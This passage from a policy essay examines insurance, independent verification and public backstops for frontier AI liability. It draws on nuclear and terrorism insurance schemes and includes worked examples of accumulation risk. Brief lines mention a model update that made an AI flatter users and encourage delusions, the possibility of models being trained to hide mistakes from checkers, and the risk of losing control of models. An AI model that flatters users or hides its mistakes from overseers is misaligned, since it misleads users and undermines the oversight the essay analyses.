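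A full shield would defeat the patient's claim simply because the certificate was valid on the day of the injury. California's bill was at first close to a full shield. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), describes the March 2025 version as providing "civil immunity" for harms caused by certified AI. An amended version replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final law contains neither.

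These differences matter to insurers because a shield makes a certificate valuable even if the tests behind it are useless. If a shield blocked nine out of ten claims against certified developers, an insurer would save money by requiring certification, and the victims would bear the losses. When a certificate is only evidence, the insurer benefits mainly if certification prevents accidents or helps show that the developer was careful. California's version therefore fits an insurance condition much better than Ohio's.

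### The case for insurers as verifiers

Weil thinks the IVO model repeats the mistake that discredited credit-rating agencies in 2008. Banks had bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a low rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies were under pressure to be lenient, and they gave their top rating to many securities that later failed. Weil expects developers to shop for IVOs in the same way, especially if a passing grade also protects them from lawsuits.

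The comparison with rating agencies is a good one because government approval did not prevent the problem there. American regulators had officially recognised the main agencies since 1975, but a 2006 law barred those regulators from controlling the agencies' methods. Oversight would be much stronger under Ohio's attorney general, who would have to approve an IVO's methods before licensing it and could later reject changes to them.

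Weil doubts that governments could do this well. He argues that if a public body had enough expertise to second-guess the IVOs, there would be much less reason to hand them the work. This seems somewhat overstated, because rechecking a sample of assessments takes far fewer experts than carrying out all of them. But governments would still have to compete with AI companies for those experts, and political pressure could make officials reluctant to revoke a licence.

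He would instead make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers judge their safety. His best example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians do not choose the cars that might hit them, so they cannot reward carmakers for better brakes. Insurers pay many of their claims, so they have a reason to want safer cars. Much of the harm from frontier AI could also fall on people who never used the product.

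Weil accepts that an insurer's incentive disappears for losses it could never pay. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He sees disclosure as an extension of normal practice, because American insurers already file many of their prices and policy wordings with state regulators. He would also keep some public oversight of extreme risks.

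### Problems with relying on insurers

Developers could shop for a lenient insurer too. Cyber insurers often avoided thorough tests for fear of losing customers. Even if insurance were compulsory, developers would still choose their insurer. Weil replies that an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims.

The 2008 crisis suggests that this discipline can fail. Specialist insurers such as Ambac had guaranteed payments on some of the same kinds of mortgage securities that the agencies had rated too highly. These insurers badly misjudged the risk even though they stood to lose their own money, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

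Rare disasters are especially easy to underprice. An accident with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in a decade. An underwriter who ignored the risk could report ten profitable years and move to another job before a claim arrived.

Even an insurer that correctly estimates the chance of a disaster may charge for only a small part of the harm. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay only $2 million a year. The premium would give the developer little reason to spend $20 million on preventing the disaster, although society would gain a great deal if it did.

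Insurers also answer to their owners. CSIS concedes that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not weigh any public interest beyond their own losses, although it adds that legislation has often been impossible to pass or out of date by the time it passed. An AI model that spread political disinformation could do serious damage without producing an insurance claim. An IVO could test for this risk if its licence covered it. Ohio's bill is limited to personal injury and property damage, but Connecticut's pilot also covers privacy and "other harms".

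Weil's disclosure rule would help outsiders notice when an insurer had been careless, but it could also discourage good assessments. If an insurer spent $2 million studying a developer and had to publish the results, a rival could read them for free and offer a lower price. People suing the developer would read them too, so the insurer's lawyers might prefer vague language. Sending the full assessment to a regulator in confidence and publishing a summary would avoid much of these problems.

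### The reply from supporters of IVOs

Supporters of IVOs can point out that the newer bills add safeguards to licensing. Ohio's bill and the FRONTIER Act would require licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding sources. The FRONTIER Act would also require a separate yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety plans, and would bar the developer and this auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

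A ban of this kind stops an auditor from owning shares in its client but does little about the auditor's dependence on the client's fees. That problem could be worse for frontier AI than it was for credit ratings, because three companies supply the models behind most deployments. An IVO that specialised in frontier developers might have only one or two clients and could not afford to lose one.

The threat of revocation could balance this pressure if the rules reward honesty. The most promising version is in the FRONTIER Act, which would let an IVO keep its licence after a client's model turned out to be unsafe if the IVO had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to document the faults they find.

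Ohio's rule is harsher. The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent, even if the assessment had been careful. The exception would be if the public interest required a second chance. IVOs might respond by refusing to assess useful but risky products. Officials might also hesitate to close one of only a handful of IVOs, since all its clients would need a new IVO at once.

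Lawmakers could also weaken these incentives by shielding the IVOs themselves from liability. A June draft of the federal bill would have done this, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. An IVO that could lose its licence but never had to pay damages would have less to fear from a bad assessment.

IVOs can examine developers that buy no outside insurance, which is one clear advantage they have over insurers. Under the FRONTIER Act, Google would need an IVO even if it covered all its AI losses through a captive insurer.

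### Combining the arrangements

The government could license the IVOs and let each developer's insurer choose one from the list. The insurer would pay the IVO and recover the cost through the premium, so the developer would still bear the expense. But the developer could not dismiss an IVO for a critical report. The insurer would lose money if it chose a careless IVO, and the licence would guarantee a minimum standard even if competition tempted insurers to choose the cheapest.

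Weil's proposal leaves room for this, and he suggests Congress could link verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act. The IVO could also share the loss. If it had to pay the first $5 million of any claim caused by a fault its tests should have found, it would have a direct reason to look for faults. The amount would have to be small enough for a specialist IVO to afford, or only large firms could act as IVOs.

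A regulator would have to appoint the IVO for developers that insure themselves. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign rating agencies to securities so that banks could not choose them. The final law ordered a study first, and regulators never introduced the system. The regulator should also receive the IVO's full report, because the insurer has little reason to worry about losses above the policy limit.

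At Lloyd's, the lead underwriter could appoint the IVO and share its report and cost with the syndicates that follow. Accepting any licensed IVO would also reduce the risk under competition law. Underwriters have no official list to choose from yet, because Connecticut's pilot does not begin until October 2027 and California has until January 2028 to write its criteria.

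## What happens to losses too large to insure?

An insurer can pay for many separate accidents but may not survive one fault that produces thousands of claims in the same month. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it is a large part of why they offer frontier developers so little cover. CSIS reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

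### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI. Each policy has a $5 million limit and a 1 percent chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $50 million in total.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $5 million loss in any year. On average, it will pay $50 million a year. If the companies fail independently, it will have no more than 19 claims in 99.5 percent of years, costing $95 million, or about twice the average. Now suppose all the companies rely on the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that this model fails and causes a full loss at every one of them. The average is still $50 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other.

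Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a once-in-200-years loss, and Lloyd's starts from the same standard. The table shows how this affects the insurer's prices, assuming that investors want a 10 percent yearly return on their capital. In one case, the companies are divided evenly among three models that fail independently.

| | Independent failures | Three shared models | One shared model |
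|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1-in-200-year claims | $95 million | $1.67 billion | $5 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $45 million | $1.62 billion | $4.95 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $4.5 million | $162 million | $495 million |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $54,500 | $212,000 | $545,000 |

Expected claims are the same in every column, but each policy costs ten times as much when the companies share one model. Few companies would pay $545,000 for $5 million of cover, so the insurer would probably exclude failures of the model or offer much lower limits. Trout and colleagues report that insurers now do both, and call these methods blunt but effective.

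The 1-in-200 rule can also leave out the risk of a shared model failing. Suppose each company has a 0.9 percent chance of a loss through its own mistakes and a 0.1 percent chance through the shared model. Expected claims are still about $50 million, but the 1-in-200-year total is only about $90 million, because a once-in-1,000-years model failure is too rare to affect that figure. The insurer would meet its regulator's requirement and still owe $5 billion if the model failed.

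### Where a shared failure could start

Three companies supply the models behind most deployments, so the middle column may be the closest to reality. Trout and colleagues describe a mild example of how a fault could spread. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it flattered them and even encouraged delusions. Every product built on the updated model could have acquired the same fault at once.

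Companies share cloud providers and software as well as models. Three cloud providers supply roughly 60 percent of the computing services that AI agents run on. Security researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with one Salesforce product. Agents from different companies may also react to one another in ways that cause failures, much as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in share prices. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full time.

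A court ruling could cause a shared loss without any technical fault. If an appeal court made companies liable for a kind of AI error they had not had to pay for before, insurers would owe more on thousands of policies on the same day. No safety test could prevent that, though a widely accepted standard might make rulings more predictable.

There are some reasons for optimism. Most companies that build AI products keep a backup model from another provider, and developers often fix flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues know of no shared AI failure that has caused a catastrophic loss. But a backup helps only if someone notices that the main model has failed, and an agent's plausible wrong answers can go unnoticed for a long time.

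### Losses beyond any insurer

Reinsurers worldwide had $648 billion of capital at the end of 2025, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports*, and they need it for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they cover. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 25 times as much, and warns that an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost at least that. Neither reinsurers nor any AI developer could pay such a sum.

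Trout and colleagues think private insurers could survive AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They regard losses above $50 billion as almost impossible to insure privately.

Insurers can make a disaster worse by withdrawing afterwards. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, only $56 billion of it from deaths and destroyed property. Frightened consumers caused most of the rest, but insurers also began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Builders and airlines then could not meet the insurance terms in their loans, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government intervened.

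### How the nuclear industry divides the bill

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes American nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more, every operator pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. A 5 percent surcharge could bring the total to a little over $16 billion.

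If a reactor accident in Ohio did $4 billion of harm, insurers would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would share the remaining $3.5 billion, at about $37 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors in other states would owe about $370 million for an accident it had nothing to do with, so it has a strong reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

The government, which writers on AI often describe as the scheme's final layer, has made a fairly weak promise. If the money runs out, Congress has to consider whether victims need more help, but it has not committed itself to any amount. The law also caps what operators owe, so some victims of a very large accident might never receive full compensation. The scheme has never run out of money. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half of what they had available.

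### How Britain and America insure terrorism

Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain after the Provisional IRA bombed the City of London in 1992 and 1993. Insurers and the government responded by creating Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorist damage to commercial property and the resulting loss of business. It has more than 100 members, including Lloyd's syndicates.

Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) shows £13.1 billion available for claims on 31 March 2026. Members would pay about the first £450 million. The rest would come from Pool Re's £7.4 billion fund, £2.75 billion of reinsurance, a £100 million catastrophe bond and the £2.37 billion that Pool Re has paid the Treasury. If claims exceeded the total, the Treasury would lend Pool Re as much as it needed. The Treasury has never had to do this, since Pool Re has paid only £634 million for 13 attacks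 since 1993.

The American scheme, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, shares each insurer's losses with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack that caused more than $5 million of losses and total losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums for the kinds of insurance in the scheme, and the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that.

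So an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of terrorism claims would pay the first $200 million. The government would pay $400 million of the other $500 million, and the insurer would pay $300 million in total. Once losses across the industry reach $100 billion, neither the government nor any insurer has to pay for losses above that amount.

Congress has gradually moved more of the cost of terrorism losses to insurers. A 2015 law cut the government's share from 85 to 80 percent and doubled the yearly threshold from $100 million to $200 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current scheme ends in December 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, according to Insurance Business' *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences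 await resolution* that the Senate had also passed a seven-year extension by late September.

Government support does not ensure that businesses buy insurance. American insurers must offer terrorism cover, but their customers can decline it, according to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Extension Act*. In Britain, Pool Re estimates that about 95 percent of small and medium-sized businesses have no terrorism cover.

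### Why these schemes fit AI badly

A reactor meltdown has a known site and operator, but an AI failure may have no single site. Suppose a model update makes AI agents slightly too likely to approve invoices, and 4,000 companies lose $2 million each over five months before anyone notices. The losses total $8 billion, but none looks like a catastrophe on its own. Officials would have to decide whether this was one event or 4,000, when it began, and which companies should have noticed sooner.

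Lawyers could argue about such questions for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the attack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion of claims at stake. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case. CSIS therefore wants any AI scheme to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the combined losses must be, and which official decides.

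The terrorism schemes do not solve this problem. The Treasury secretary can certify a cyberattack as terrorism, so the American scheme might pay if terrorists used AI to shut down a port. It would pay nothing for the invoice failure, because nobody intended any harm. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, an opinion article for actuaries, Hermann questions whether a scheme designed for physical attacks would work even for cyberterrorism.

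Price-Anderson also needs many contributors. Raising $15 billion from five AI developers would cost each of them $3 billion, and the one that caused the accident might already be bankrupt. All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so those claims all go to one scheme. Many ordinary policies may still cover AI without mentioning it, which is known as silent cover, so insurers would first have to settle, by agreement or in court, which losses belonged in the new scheme.

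### The layers proposed for AI

Trout and colleagues nevertheless think Price-Anderson offers a useful model. In their sketch, ordinary insurers would pay first, the AI industry would pay next, and the government would cover losses beyond that. According to CSIS, the sketch has insurers paying roughly $500 million and the industry paying in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues say the proportions are only illustrative.

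Developers would supply much of the industry's share through a mutual like the nuclear industry's. Trout and colleagues hope the mutual would also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. They do not expect traditional insurers to provide most of the money.

Investors could provide some of the cover through catastrophe bonds. They would put the money into a trust at the start, so the mutual would not depend on their ability to pay later, but tying up the money makes the cover expensive. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Some researchers hope that bond prices would reveal how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because investors know far less than the developers do. Defining a clear trigger would again be a problem.

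The law could make other developers pay what a bankrupt developer still owed, an arrangement known as shared residual liability. If a developer caused $30 billion of harm but could pay only $12 billion, its rivals would owe the remaining $18 billion. Weil supports this idea because it would give each company a stake in how careful the others are. However, it might also discourage a small, careful developer from entering the market.

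The two reports disagree somewhat about timing. Trout and colleagues want governments and insurers to start now, since the September 2001 attacks showed what happens when nobody has prepared. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but delay it until there is better data on AI losses. Waiting makes sense for setting prices, but data on small losses may never reveal much about the catastrophes the scheme is meant to cover.

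### Subsidy and moral hazard

A public backstop creates moral hazard, which CSIS overlooks when it argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cope without it. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $60 billion of harm, and the government pays for everything above $20 billion. A safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $30 million of harm a year. But it would save the developer and its insurers only $10 million a year, so they would have no financial reason to buy it.

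The government could correct this by charging for its support. A fair price would be $40 million a year without the safety measure and $20 million with it. The measure would then save the private parties $30 million in total, and they would buy it.

Trout and colleagues warn that the American terrorism scheme works as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The government charges no premium, though insurers must repay at least part of any money they receive, as the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* notes. This repayment does little to reward precautions taken before an attack. By contrast, Pool Re pays the Treasury every year, and Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest profit.

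Even a government that had ruled out a backstop would probably rescue victims and important companies after a huge AI disaster, and developers know this. An explicit scheme at least lets the government charge for the support and attach conditions to it.

### Do ordinary precautions prevent extreme losses?

Weil accepts that insurers will not price the most extreme risks, but he argues that insurance would still reduce them. Better protection against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents all prevent ordinary claims, and he thinks largely the same measures would prevent a catastrophe. He points to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage but involved containment failures that could matter in a much worse incident.

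This argument is convincing when small and large losses begin in the same way. A thief could use a stolen model for fraud or to attack a power grid, and the same security stops both. The argument is much less convincing for biological weapons. Insurers do not receive regular small claims for them, so training a model to refuse requests for help making them may save the developer's insurer nothing in a normal year.

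The argument can also fail because insurers fund too little checking. Checking 5 percent of an agent's actions might catch most of the mistakes that lead to claims, since common mistakes recur. Catching an agent that does something disastrous once in ten million actions could require checking nearly all of them. An insurer whose loss is capped at $500 million might reasonably pay for the cheaper system instead of the better one.

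Other industries have confused the two kinds of safety. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. An AI company could likewise reduce wrong refunds and invented facts every year without learning anything about the risk of losing control of its models. It might even increase that risk if it trained them to hide mistakes from the people checking them.

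A certification condition could increase accumulation risk. In the example of 1,000 companies divided evenly among three models, each model has a 1 percent chance of failing. Suppose only one developer gets a certificate, its model has a 0.6 percent chance of failing, and insurers make every customer switch to it. Expected claims fall from $50 million to $30 million a year, but the 1-in-200-year loss rises from $1.67 billion to $5 billion. Insurers could limit this effect by charging more for the most widely used model, or by waiting to require certification until several developers had certificates.

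Trout would rather have insurers knowingly cover some catastrophes. This is more direct than hoping that ordinary precautions will be enough, but it would not cover harm above the policy limit. Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. If a court found that an incident had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the developer would owe an extra $10 million. Courts would struggle to estimate such chances, and some scholars would rather restrict punitive damages to make AI easier to insure.

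### Certification as the price of public support

A government that agreed to pay for extreme losses could require developers to hold a safety certificate. The United States did something similar with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects companies that sell anti-terrorism technology from some lawsuits if the technology passes a government review. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI backstop could come with security and transparency requirements, but they do not specifically propose a certificate.

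The certificate would have to cover the developer as a whole, not just one product. Officials could add evidence that private assessors cannot get. Trout and colleagues suggest that officials share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Enforcing the certification requirement would be awkward. Suppose a developer's certificate lapsed in March and its model caused a $70 billion disaster in April. If the government refused to pay, the victims would suffer for the developer's failure, and voters would probably not accept that. It would be better for the government to pay the victims anyway and recover as much as possible from the developer. The government could also charge uncertified developers more, or forbid them to operate, as it does with unlicensed reactors.

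Pool Re is a model for another way to apply the certification condition. Since April 2026 it has given insurers a discount on their reinsurance if they include terrorism cover in small businesses' policies as standard. A public pool for AI could give a discount to insurers that covered only certified developers, or refuse to reinsure the others. Every insurer that wanted the pool's support would then face the same rule, so a Lloyd's syndicate that required a certificate would be less likely to lose the customer to a competitor. Google and Meta could still avoid the rule by insuring themselves, unless the law required them to join.
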